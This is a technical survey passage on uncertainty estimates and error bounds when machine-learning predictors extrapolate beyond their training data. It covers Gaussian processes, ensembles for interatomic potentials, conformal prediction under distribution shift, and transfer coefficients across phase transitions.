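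Averaging over the random weights does not cancel their effect. Suppose a ReLU unit's total input is 0 without the corner pixel, the pixel's value is 1, and its weight is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The unit then outputs 1 or 0, with an average of 0.5, whereas a weight of zero would give 0. The same problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training data.

Izmailov and colleagues also tested an ensemble of ten standard networks, which did better than the Bayesian networks on most kinds of image corruption. One Bayesian network was no better than chance at recognising digits in images with fog or altered brightness, while the ensemble was over 90% accurate. Many Bayesian approximations that need less compute avoid this failure because they do not reproduce the posterior closely.

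These tests measured accuracy. The random weights do reflect real ignorance, since no training image shows what a bright corner means. Accuracy improved with a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training inputs do not vary. That prior assumes those directions will not matter later, which the training data cannot confirm.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process places a prior directly on functions. The developer chooses a kernel $k(x, x')$, which gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs and usually shrinks with the distance between them. After training, the variance of the function at a new input $x_*$ is

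$$\sigma_*^2 = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^{\top}(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_*,$$

where $K$ holds the covariances among the training inputs, $k_*$ those between the training inputs and $x_*$, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The first term is the prior variance. The second is the reduction due to the data, and it vanishes far from them. With one noise-free training point and the common kernel $v e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$, where $d$ is distance, the variance is $v(1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2})$. It reaches 63% of the prior variance at $d = \ell$ and 98% at $d = 2\ell$.

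Unlike a ReLU network, a Gaussian process of this kind always becomes less certain as inputs move away from the data. But the prior variance $v$ caps the uncertainty, and the length $\ell$ determines how quickly it reaches the cap. Developers usually estimate both from the training data. For the cubic function, a prior that matches the mean and spread of the training outputs gives a 95% interval of about −6 to 6 far from the data, so it fails at $x = 5$, as the best constant prediction did. A smooth kernel can also mislead across a phase transition, where a material's properties may jump.

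In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) measured how much prediction intervals depend on the kernel. One task was to train on ship speeds up to 21 knots and predict the condition of the ship's turbine at 24 to 27 knots. With the default kernel, the 95% intervals contained every true value but were twice as wide as the target's range. With the kernels that performed best on held-out training data, the intervals were 1.39 times the range and contained 80% of the true values.

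In another task, the researchers predicted the heating needs of buildings with more window area than any in the training set. Choosing the kernel in the same way raised coverage from 8% to 48%. Across all the methods they tuned, the improvement on held-out training data was almost uncorrelated (0.04) with the improvement under the most severe shifts.

### The carbon study

Kurniawan and colleagues examined whether an ensemble's spread can be used to estimate its error in simulations of materials. They trained interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them much faster than density functional theory (DFT), the quantum-mechanical calculation that these potentials replace. The dataset contained 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms in diamond, graphite, and single- and double-layer graphene. Most came from simulations of moving atoms at 300 to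 900 kelvin, and some were single graphene sheets stretched or compressed by up to 3%.

The researchers built ensembles of 100 models with each of the four methods described earlier. Every network had three hidden layers of 128 tanh units. They used 90% of the arrangements for training. On the rest, the typical energy error was between 6.2 and 9.2 meV per atom, close to the error on the training data and within the expected accuracy of DFT.

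On these test arrangements, the average spread was similar to the average error. The bootstrap ensemble's spread followed individual errors most closely, but was often too small, particularly for forces. The researchers attribute the small spread to the training data, because many arrangements are snapshots of the same simulation and resampling them adds little variety. For the other methods, spread generally correlated only weakly with error.

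Kurniawan and colleagues then predicted the energy of perfect crystals while stretching or compressing them by up to 10%. For graphene and graphite near their natural atomic spacing, the DFT energies lay within one standard deviation of the ensemble mean. Under larger stretching or compression, the error grew faster than the ensemble's spread. For diamond, most DFT energies lay outside the one-standard-deviation band, which should contain about two thirds of them. When diamond was stretched, the predicted energy flattened out while the true energy rose.

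As the crystals moved beyond the training data, the uncertainty at first rose modestly, then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened with all four methods and all three crystals, although for graphene and graphite it appeared only when the researchers extended the range to 20%. A low uncertainty could therefore mean that an arrangement was either close to the training data or far outside it.

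To find where the training data ended, the researchers reduced the description of each atom's surroundings to two numbers that preserved 98% of the variation. On a plot of these two numbers, strongly compressed graphene and graphite fell outside the training data. The diamond crystals hardly overlapped with the training data, even though it included 759 diamond arrangements.

One possible reason for the falling spread is saturation, where the outputs of tanh units are close to 1 or −1 and barely respond to changes in their input. In strongly compressed graphene, the final units were saturated and the spread was small. Under milder compression, their outputs varied more and the spread was larger. But the units were also saturated near the natural spacing, inside the training data, so saturation does not fully explain the pattern. SchNet, a graph neural network trained on the same data, was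 also overconfident outside it, and in some cases its uncertainty levelled off as the crystals moved further from the training data.

Raising the dropout rate from its initial 10% widened the uncertainty bands for stretched diamond but had little effect under compression. At 80%, the network could no longer learn the energy curve and predicted a nearly flat line. The study used the raw spread without recalibrating it. Multiplying the spread by a constant would widen the bands, but wherever the spread falls as the error grows, it would still fall.

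### Comparisons across methods

In a 2026 comparison, Haußmann and colleagues fitted the same curve with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian network trained by variational inference, a repulsive ensemble, and a network with conformal intervals. All four had close to their stated coverage inside the training range, but none did when the test included points outside it. They conclude that intervals outside the training range reflect each method's assumptions more than the data.

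They also trained classifiers on two overlapping groups of points after removing the data from a central square. Ensembles and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo broadly separated uncertainty due to noise, where the groups overlap, from uncertainty due to missing data, inside the square. The network trained by variational inference was also uncertain inside the square, but this uncertainty was classified as noise. A user who relied on that label would wrongly conclude that collecting data in the square would not help.

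Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, using 95% intervals. For a mild shift, they tested mainly on one end of the range of a physical variable, such as temperature, but included some training data from the whole range. For a severe shift, they tested on conditions that were rare or absent in the training data. The table shows average results for four of the methods, with interval width as a fraction of the target's full range.

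| Method | Coverage, no shift | Coverage, mild shift | Coverage, severe shift | Width, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Bayesian network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The Gaussian process had the highest coverage of the four under a severe shift, but its intervals averaged more than half the width of the target's full range. The type of shift mattered more than the method. Across the 11 methods that always gave an interval, coverage averaged 0.46 on the five datasets that required extrapolation and 0.81 on the other two.

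In one of those two, researchers calibrated an air-quality sensor on data up to the end of November and tested it through the winter. For any single input variable, at most 1.6% of the later values lay outside the range of the calibration data. But the relation between the sensor's signals and the gas concentration had changed, and the Gaussian process's coverage fell to about 0.7. A method that measures only how unusual an input is cannot detect such a change.

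The ensemble's intervals did help identify large errors in this benchmark. Under severe shifts, the median rank correlation between interval width and error size was 0.65 across datasets, where 1 means that the widest intervals always accompany the largest errors. An engineer could therefore check the predictions with the widest intervals first. Lawal and colleagues suggest that rescaling the intervals with errors from the new conditions could restore coverage, but they did not test whether a scale fitted to the original data would work. In the cubic example, no single scale would work, because the required factor rises from 7 to 112.

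### Warnings on molecules and materials

Ensembles are widely used in chemistry, and *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) calls them a strong practical baseline. It notes that distance from the training data, a common alternative, measures how unfamiliar a molecule is rather than how wrong the prediction will be.

A large test in May 2026 was less favourable to ensembles. In *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026) trained four versions of an interatomic potential and compared their spread with the error on 3.76 million held-out molecules. The rank correlation was only 0.229. They then labelled the half of the molecules with the smaller spread reliable and the other half unreliable. These labels were correct for 57.6% of molecules, while calling every molecule reliable would have been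 correct for 60%. The even split put the ensemble at a slight disadvantage, but a perfect ranking would still have been correct for 90% with the same split.

Mehdi and colleagues did better with a small classifier that uses a single potential's internal features to predict whether the potential's error will be large. It was correct for 71.6% of molecules, and for 93.2% of the roughly one quarter on which it was most confident. The classifier had an advantage because it learned from examples with known errors. The test also used held-out molecules rather than a deliberately unfamiliar group, so the results are stronger evidence about ranking errors within familiar chemistry than about extrapolation.

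Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, tested unfamiliar groups using 1,375 tasks and 12 graph neural networks. They combined dropout with evidential regression, in which a network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible means and variances. In most tasks, the combined estimate correlated better with the error than the other estimates they tried. But a good correlation does not establish coverage. Haußmann and colleagues also caution that the ignorance term in evidential methods does not always behave like a true posterior variance.

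In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026) tested shallow ensembles, which need less computation than full ensembles. A shallow ensemble attaches several small output networks to one existing potential and measures how much they disagree. The researchers trained shallow ensembles and two other estimators on large materials databases, then applied them to seven datasets on how strongly molecules bind to surfaces. When the estimators had seen no examples from the new datasets, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error ranged from below zero to 0.76, depending on the dataset and estimator.

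Richer features and more varied training data helped. With the weaker potential and smaller database, the shallow ensemble's correlation was negative on four of the seven datasets. With the stronger potential and larger database, it was negative only on the dataset of medium-sized organic molecules. On almost all the datasets, the ensembles' uncertainty was also better than chance at identifying failed simulations, in which the atoms settled into a different structure from the one DFT predicts.

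The sizes of the uncertainty estimates were still unreliable. Schmid and colleagues measured miscalibration on a scale from 0 to 0.5, and some estimators averaged more than 0.35 on the new datasets, against about 0.1 or less on familiar materials. Further training on examples from the hardest datasets made the correlation between uncertainty and error consistently positive. That training requires DFT calculations for the new molecules, so the improvement comes from new data in the region where the potential had been extrapolating.

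## What can be guaranteed without assumptions about the unseen region?

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, gives intervals with a proven coverage rate. The proof holds for any predictor and any data distribution, but it requires new cases to come from the same source as the calibration cases. Statisticians have relaxed this requirement in several ways, but each either needs some overlap between the calibration data and the new data or adds an assumption about how errors behave where the two don't overlap.

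### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, produces 90% intervals in five steps:

1. Divide the examples at random into a training set and a calibration set of $n$ examples.
2. Fit the predictor to the training set.
3. Measure the size of its error on each calibration example and sort the errors.
4. Take the $k$-th smallest error, where $k$ is $0.9(n+1)$ rounded up.
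5. For each new input, report the prediction plus or minus that error.

With 99 calibration errors, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 3 degrees and the predictor outputs 20 degrees, the interval runs from 17 to 23 degrees. With fewer than nine calibration examples, $k$ is larger than $n$, and the method returns an infinite interval.

The proof of coverage assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. If there are no ties, the new case's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 errors. The interval contains the true value exactly when the new error is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. This happens when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. The proof doesn't depend on the predictor's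 accuracy, so a poor predictor also has 90% coverage, but with wider intervals.

This 90% is an average over inputs. Every interval has the same width, so the intervals can be too wide where the predictor is accurate and too narrow where it is not.

Outside the training data, the new case is no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. In the earlier cubic example, a ReLU network predicts 44 at $x = 5$, where the true value is 125. If the 90th smallest calibration error were 0.1, the interval would be 43.9 to 44.1. In one engineering test outside the training range, conformal intervals contained the true value in none of 14 cases.

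Coverage can also fall under mild shifts. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) built 95% intervals for nine regression datasets, then reweighted the test cases towards one end of the direction in which the inputs vary most. Even under small shifts, the intervals often covered less than 95% of cases, sometimes far less.

### Reweighting the calibration errors

If only the mix of inputs changes, a statistician can correct the intervals by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each case by

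$$w(x) = \frac{\text{density of } x \text{ among the new inputs}}{\text{density of } x \text{ among the training inputs}}.$$

For a new input $x$, the half-width of the 90% interval is the smallest $q$ for which

$$\sum_{i:\, e_i \le q} w(x_i) \;\ge\; 0.9\,\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i) + w(x)\Big),$$

where $e_i$ is the error on calibration case $i$. If all the calibration cases together do not reach the required total, the interval is infinite.

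For example, suppose 10% of a hospital's training patients are over 65, and the hospital wants to use its predictor in a ward where half the patients are over 65. Younger patients have weight $0.5/0.9 = 5/9$ and older patients have weight $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The calibration set has 90 younger and 9 older patients, and the older patients have the nine largest errors. Ordinary split conformal prediction would use the 90th smallest error, which is the largest among the younger patients. Its intervals would therefore fail for most older patients, who make up half the ward.

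The younger calibration patients have a total weight of 50, the nine older ones 45, and a new older patient 5, which makes 100. Reaching 90 requires all the younger patients and eight of the older ones, so the method uses the eighth smallest of the older patients' errors.

The correction reduces the amount of useful data. A common formula for the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, gives about 36 for these 99 patients. If only 1% of the training patients were over 65 and the calibration set contained one of them, a new older patient would carry a third of the total weight and the interval would be infinite.

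The method fails when the training inputs and the new inputs come from regions that do not overlap, as when the training records are all from adults and the new patients are infants. Every adult calibration case then has weight zero, and computing an infant's weight requires dividing by zero. The coverage guarantee therefore requires that new inputs never fall where the training distribution has zero probability.

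Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, using 90% intervals and 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of test cases without a shift and 82.2% after they shifted two of the five inputs. With the true weights, coverage under the shift rose to 90.8%, but it varied more from split to split because the effective sample was smaller.

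In practice, users must estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to distinguish new inputs from training inputs. If the classifier gives an input probability $p$ of being new, the estimated weight is $p/(1-p)$, up to a constant that cancels. On the aerofoil data, coverage was 91.0% with each of the two classifiers tested.

One of them, a forest of decision trees, sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which implies an infinite weight. The researchers limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, so no weight could exceed 99. This avoids numerical problems, but if an input really has no counterpart in the training data, it replaces a correct infinite interval with a finite one that has no guarantee.

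Weights are especially hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions. Tibshirani and colleagues note that estimating them is easier if the shift acts through one known variable, such as sex when a second hospital has a different proportion of men and women. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the same approach when the mix of outputs changes rather than the mix of inputs.

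Reweighting also assumes covariate shift. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) explains that users can often estimate a change in the inputs from the new inputs alone, but cannot use them to identify a change in the relation between input and output, such as the one in Lawal and colleagues' air-quality sensor.

### Protection against every shift up to a chosen size

Cauchois and colleagues do not try to estimate the shift. Their intervals keep their coverage under every shift up to a size $\rho$ that the user chooses. They measure size by a family of formulas called f-divergences. One member of the family is

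$$\rho = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r - 1)^2\big],$$

where $r$ is the ratio of the new density to the old one and the average runs over the old distribution. Without a shift, $r$ is 1 everywhere and $\rho$ is zero.

Suppose an interval covers a share $\beta$ of cases from the old distribution. After any shift of size at most $\rho$, it still covers at least

$$\beta - \sqrt{2\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)}$$

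of cases, or zero if this is negative. To guarantee 90%, the user sets this expression to 0.9, solves for $\beta$, and calibrates the intervals to that higher level.

| Largest shift $\rho$ | Coverage needed on the old distribution |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 93.5% |
| 0.1 | 97.3% |
| 1 | 99.5% |

Calibrating to a higher level requires more data. With 99 calibration cases and $\rho = 1$, even an interval based on the largest error guarantees only about 85% coverage.

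The hospital's change from 10% to 50% older patients has a size of 0.89, so the robust method must also cover about 99.5% of the original patients here. To cover 90% of the ward, the weighted method must cover all the younger patients and 80% of the older ones, which is only 98% of the original patients. The robust method needs more because it also protects against worse shifts of the same size, including changes in the relation between input and output. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* combines the two methods, using weights for the change in inputs and a chosen $\rho$ for the change in that relation.

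The calculation depends only on how the distribution of errors changes, so it remains valid for unfamiliar inputs if the predictor's errors on them are of the usual size. But a shift of finite size cannot produce errors that were impossible under the old distribution. In the cubic example, if the network's errors never exceed 0.2 between −2 and 2, no finite $\rho$ allows for its error of 81 at $x = 5$.

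Choosing $\rho$ therefore means judging how bad future cases could be. Cauchois and colleagues base it on variation within the existing data. They search the calibration set for the large groups of similar inputs, such as the third of inputs furthest along some direction, where the predictor does worst. They then make $\rho$ large enough to cover those groups at the desired rate. This assumes that future cases will be no harder than the hardest large group already seen. The researchers call their method for estimating plausible shifts heuristic, and say that how to choose the right level of robustness is perhaps the most glaring open question.

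They tested the approach on new image collections that other researchers had built by following the original procedures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For classification, the method returns a set of possible labels instead of an interval. Ordinary conformal sets covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet ones instead of 90%. The robust sets covered more images in each case and were not much larger. These shifts were mild because the new collections closely resembled the originals.

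### Why coverage at a single input is impossible

All these guarantees hold on average over inputs. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that guaranteeing coverage at each input requires intervals of infinite expected length, because a finite data set cannot rule out a sudden jump in the output near the input of interest.

No method can guarantee 90% coverage at an input $x$ for every possible distribution with an interval of finite expected length. Suppose a method has this coverage guarantee with 1,000 examples, and the output changes to one million only in a region around $x$ so small that 1,000 random draws will almost certainly miss it. The method almost always receives the same data as before, so it returns the same interval. Because the guarantee also covers the changed distribution, that interval must contain one million about 90% of the time. The same argument applies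 to every other number, so the interval's expected length must be infinite.

This argument needs a tiny region that the sample misses if we are inside the support, but outside the support the region can be any size because no sample will contain points from it. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes that other researchers have proved similar results for estimating the mean or median output at an input, so estimating either of these instead of an interval for individual cases does not avoid the problem.

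Weaker guarantees are possible. The 99.5% intervals mentioned earlier cover at least 95% of any group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, because even if all their misses fell in one such group, they would be at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues show that intervals can be narrower if they need to cover only a limited collection of groups, such as patients whose records are close to a given record, but those groups must still contain data. If the output is assumed to change smoothly with the input, coverage is achievable in the limit of unlimited data at each input around which data accumulate.

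### Error bounds for a new domain

Theorists have also bounded a predictor's average error in a new setting, known as the target domain, using its error in the setting where it was trained, the source domain. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied this problem for classifiers with few or no labelled examples from the target. A label here is the correct output for an input. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, writes out one of their bounds. Leaving aside the term for limited training data, its core is

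$$R_T(h) \;\le\; R_S(h) + \mathbb{E}_S\,|f_S(x) - f_T(x)| + d(S, T).$$

Here $R_S(h)$ and $R_T(h)$ are the error rates of a classifier $h$ in the source and target domains, and $f_S$ and $f_T$ are the true relations between input and label. The middle term is how often $f_S$ and $f_T$ disagree on source inputs. The last term is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two domains in the probability of any set of inputs.

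Suppose a classifier has a 5% error rate in the source domain and the distance between the domains is 0.2. If the true relations are the same, the error rate in the target domain is at most 25%. If they disagree on 30% of source inputs, the bound rises to 55%. Source labels give an estimate of $R_S$, and unlabelled inputs from both domains can give information about the distance, but estimating the disagreement between the relations requires labels from the target domain.

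When the supports do not overlap, the distance is 1, and the bound only limits the error rate to 100%, even if the relation has not changed. Ben-David and colleagues therefore also use a narrower distance, which counts only differences that the available classifiers can detect. It can be small even when the supports are separate. In that version, the disagreement term becomes

$$\lambda = \min_{h}\,\big[R_S(h) + R_T(h)\big],$$

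the lowest combined error that any single available classifier achieves on both domains.

The term $\lambda$ also depends on the missing labels. Suppose a hospital has labelled records for adults and unlabelled records for infants. A fast heartbeat might indicate the same illness in both groups, or it might indicate illness in adults and be normal in infants. The hospital's data would look identical in the two cases, but $\lambda$ could be small in the first and large in the second. Users of the bound have to assume that $\lambda$ is small, meaning that one classifier could work well in both domains.

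### Rehearsing the extrapolation

Some researchers have adapted conformal intervals to extrapolation by calibrating them on predictions that are themselves extrapolations. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) does this for scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a large model's loss (a measure of its error) from training runs that use less compute. The paper's formula had the lowest extrapolation error in 16 of 18 comparisons with other formulas. Bryant and Liu added intervals because of the two exceptions.

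The method for computing these intervals sorts the runs along the axis of extrapolation, such as computing power. It fits the formula to the lowest 40% of runs and records the formula's errors on the rest. It then moves the cut up by 5% and repeats until the cut passes 85%. The method doesn't use a bootstrap ensemble because the ensemble's spread would miss the error of a formula with the wrong shape.

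Each recorded error is the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the actual loss, and the lower and upper quantiles of these errors give a 90% interval. For example, if the predicted loss is 2.0 and 90% of the errors lie between −0.02 and 0.05, the interval runs from $2.0\,e^{-0.05} = 1.90$ to $2.0\,e^{0.02} = 2.04$.

Bryant and Liu also tried this on seven language models that had used 1.7 to 5.4 times more computing power than any run in the fitted data. Their formula's predictions were close to the actual losses, and its intervals were narrow. An older formula overestimated the losses and had a wider interval. However, seven models are too few to check a 90% coverage rate.

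The approach assumes that the next extrapolation will go about as well as the rehearsed ones. The cubic function shows how this can fail. Suppose a predictor follows the tangent line past the edge of its data. If the data stop at $x = 1$, the prediction at $x = 2$ is 4 and the error is 4. If the data stop at $x = 2$, the prediction at $x = 3$ is 20 and the error is 7. Rehearsals with earlier cuts give a half-width of at most 4, which is much better than the 0.1 from ordinary calibration but still too small to cover the error of 7.

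### Widening the interval with distance

In *Conformalised Imprecise Inference for Robust Extrapolation Under Limited Data* (2026), Chen and Ferson let the uncertainty grow with distance from the centre of the training data. They measure how far the predictions for a calibration set differ from the observations, and fit upper and lower polynomial curves to these differences as a function of distance. Beyond the training data, they use the upper curve to widen the prediction into a probability box, a band that contains a range of possible distributions for the output.

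One test used 40 noisy training points from a cubic curve between −4 and 4, and the band enclosed the observations out to −8 and 8. Other tests used eight standard datasets, with test inputs far from the centre of the data. The boxes covered every distant test case in all eight, while a network with a variance output covered between 15% and 86%.

But the boxes were very wide. For distant inputs, their average width, as a multiple of the range that holds the middle 90% of the outputs, was 1.2 for a dataset on yachts, 13 for concrete, 75 for a power plant and 242 for ship propulsion. Guessing that middle 90% range every time would give a narrower interval than the average box in all four datasets. For the power plant and ship propulsion, the boxes were almost as wide on familiar inputs, so distance explains little of their width.

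Full coverage in these tests also does not guarantee coverage at greater distances. The upper curve is calibrated on the available data, so beyond that data it is itself an extrapolation. It bounds the error there only if the error keeps growing no faster than the polynomial.

### Tissue under large strains

Bahmani (2026), in *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling*, tested conformal intervals for the stress in soft tissue as it stretches. The method trains networks to predict lower and upper limits for the stress, so the interval can widen with strain. It then moves both limits outwards by a fixed amount, based on how far the calibration data fall outside them. The networks are also built to satisfy some physical rules, which helps keep the shape of their predictions realistic.

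Measurements from one stretching test are strongly correlated, so treating them as separate calibration cases can make the intervals too narrow. Bahmani instead treats each complete test as one case and uses the largest error in that test. The guarantee then applies to whole tests, provided the new test is exchangeable with the calibration tests.

In one experiment, Bahmani simulated the wall of a human artery with a published model and varied its material properties at random. The test data included larger strains than the training and calibration data. At moderately higher strains, the predictions followed the true response closely and the uncertainty estimates were useful. At very large strains, the intervals became narrower than the actual spread of the stress.

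The fixed correction came from smaller strains, where the stress varied less, so it did not widen the limits enough at larger strains. Bahmani adds that the networks' form may not match the true material at larger strains, and the method does not model this error. The paper recommends collecting data at those strains and retraining.

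## How do assumptions about a function's shape bound the error beyond the data?

Without data from the new region, a guarantee there has to come from an assumption about the function. The simplest assumption limits its slope. Stronger ones limit its derivatives, restrict it to a class such as low-degree polynomials, or specify how noise enters the data.

### Slope limits

The earlier slope bound assumed a predictor that is exact on the support and has the same slope limit as the true function. More generally, suppose the error at a training point $x_i$ is $e_i$, and the slopes of the true function $f$ and the predictor $\hat f$ never exceed $L$ and $\hat L$ in size. The error at a new point $x$ then satisfies

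$$|f(x) - \hat f(x)| \;\le\; e_i + (L + \hat L)\,\lVert x - x_i\rVert.$$

The bound holds for every training point, so the user can take the smallest value.

In the cubic example, a predictor that follows the tangent beyond $x = 2$ has a slope of 12, which is also the steepest slope of $x^3$ between −2 and 2. A user who sets both limits to 12 gets bounds of 24 at $x = 3$, 48 at $x = 4$ and 72 at $x = 5$. The actual errors are 7, 32 and 81, so the bound fails at $x = 5$. The slope of $x^3$ reaches 75 there, and setting $L = 75$ raises the bound to 261, more than three times the actual error.

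The user can compute $\hat L$ from the predictor but cannot determine $L$ from the data. Even without noise, the steepest slope between any two training points gives only a lower bound on $L$.

Chang, Gillette and Maulik (2024), in *Leveraging Interpolation Models and Error Bounds for Verifiable Scientific Machine Learning*, use a slope limit $L$ to bound the error of predictors that interpolate linearly between training points. When a new point lies outside the convex hull of the data, they predict at the nearest point of the hull and add $L$ times the distance to that point to the error bound. They warn that errors can be extremely large far from the hull, and suggest reporting the distance as a diagnostic. Inside the hull, they found the worst-case bound too pessimistic and replaced its constants with estimates from the data. The result was more useful for predicting the actual error,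 but the error can exceed it, so it is no longer a bound.

Distance also grows with the number of inputs. A point 0.1 beyond the data in each of 100 inputs is $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$ unit away. *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) describes the same weakness in bounds that add a penalty for the distance between two distributions, such as the earlier bound for a new domain. More training data can shrink the error on familiar inputs but not the penalty, so these bounds are useful only for small shifts.

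### The transfer coefficient

Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, instead bound the outside error by a multiple of the inside error, so the bound shrinks as the fit improves. The user must first choose a class of functions that contains the error $r = f - \hat f$, such as all polynomials up to some degree. The transfer coefficient is the worst ratio of mean squared values that any function in the class allows:

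$$\Gamma = \sup_{r \neq 0} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[r(x)^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{P}[r(x)^2]},$$

where $P$ is the distribution of the training inputs and $Q$ that of the new inputs. The mean squared error on the new inputs is then at most $\Gamma$ times the mean squared error on the familiar ones.

We can compute $\Gamma$ by writing each function in the class as a weighted sum $w^\top\phi(x)$ of fixed features, such as $1$ and $x$. The function's mean square is $w^\top A w$ outside the data and $w^\top B w$ inside, where $A$ is the average of $\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top$ over $Q$ and $B$ is its average over $P$. The weights that maximise the ratio of the outside mean square to the inside one satisfy the generalised eigenvalue problem $Aw = \lambda Bw$, and $\Gamma$ is the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$. Both matrices depend only on the inputs, so we can calculate $\Gamma$ without any outputs from the new region.

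For example, suppose the error has the form $a + bx$, the training inputs are uniform on $[-1, 1]$ and the new inputs are uniform on $[1, 2]$. The matrices are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3/2 \\ 3/2 & 7/3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix},$$

and setting the determinant of $A - \lambda B$ to zero gives $\lambda^2 - 8\lambda + \tfrac14 = 0$. The larger root is 7.97. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 on the training inputs, it is at most $0.1 \times \sqrt{7.97} = 0.28$ on the new ones. For new inputs on $[3, 4]$, the coefficient is 38 and the limit is 0.62.

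The coefficient rises quickly if the class also includes curves:

| Form of the error | New inputs on [1, 2] | New inputs on [3, 4] |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 |
| $a + bx$ | 7.97 | 38 |
| $a + bx + cx^2$ | 61 | 1,704 |

Suppose the true function is $x^2$ and the predictor is its best straight-line fit on $[-1, 1]$, which is the constant $1/3$. The error is $x^2 - 1/3$, and its mean square on $[1, 2]$ is 53.5 times its mean square on $[-1, 1]$. A user who assumed a linear error would expect a ratio of at most 7.97. Assuming a quadratic error gives a valid limit of 61, but a cubic error could exceed that limit.

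Making the class larger to be safe eventually makes the bound useless. If the class contains every function, it includes functions that are zero on all the training inputs and arbitrarily large elsewhere, so the coefficient is infinite.

An earlier bound for polynomials, by Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis, uses only the degree and the relative sizes of the regions. For new inputs on $[1, 2]$, the bound is 27 for linear errors and 3,888 for quadratic ones. The eigenvalue is much smaller because it uses the exact positions of the inputs.

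### Predicting an unseen phase

Wei and colleagues tested the coefficient on phase transitions, where a material's behaviour changes abruptly at a critical point. A magnet, for instance, loses its magnetisation above a critical temperature $T_c$. They trained predictors on one side of each transition and tested them on the other.

This can work because the abrupt change may follow from a quantity that itself varies smoothly. For the magnet, that quantity is the free energy at temperature $T$ and magnetisation $m$:

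$$f(T, m) = \frac12\Big(1 - \frac{T_c}{T}\Big)m^2 + \frac{1}{12}\Big(\frac{T_c}{T}\Big)^3 m^4 + \text{constant}.$$

The magnet settles at the magnetisation $m$ with the lowest free energy. Above $T_c$, the coefficient of $m^2$ in the free energy is positive and the minimum is at $m = 0$. Below $T_c$, the coefficient is negative and the free energy has a minimum on each side of zero, forming a double well. The training temperatures ran from 2 to 3, with $T_c = 1.5$. The magnetisation is zero throughout that range, so magnetisation data alone would not reveal the transition. But the coefficient of $m^2$ falls from 0.25 at $T = 3$ to 0.125 at $T = 2$, and a predictor that continues this trend correctly will predict the double well.

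The other four cases were the mixing energy of two components (the Flory–Huggins model), the energy of an electron coupled to vibrations of a crystal (a polaron), the temperature profile of a fluid heated from below (Rayleigh–Bénard convection), and electron emission from a superconductor. The last used experimental measurements, and the others used formulas or simulations.

For each case, the researchers drew 2,000 training points from one phase and fitted four kinds of predictor: a polynomial, a Gaussian process, a neural network, and random Fourier features (a weighted sum of cosine waves with fixed random frequencies). They chose the settings without using any outputs from the other phase. The table gives the mean squared error in the unseen region divided by the variance of the true values there. Always predicting the true average would score 1.

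| Case | Polynomial | Random Fourier features | Gaussian process | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | 0.048 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.20 |
| Superconductor | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.008 | 0.11 |
| Polaron | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.30 |
| Mixture | 0.001 | 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.32 |
| Heated fluid | 0.032 | 0.092 | 0.052 | 0.018 |

The first three methods also located the critical point to within 5% in the four cases where the predictions define one, while the network was off by 11% to 34%. The network fitted the training phase very closely, but its predictions beyond that phase tended towards a straight line or a constant. It did not produce a double well for either the magnet or the mixture.

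The heated fluid was the exception. The training data came from strong heating, where the fluid circulates, and the test data extended down to weak heating, where it is still. In a still fluid, temperature falls linearly with height, regardless of the strength of the heating. The network's tanh units levelled off outside the data, so its predictions also stopped depending on the heating, which happened to be nearly right. The network still located the onset of circulation less accurately than the other methods, with an error of 10.8% compared with 2.1% to 5.0%.

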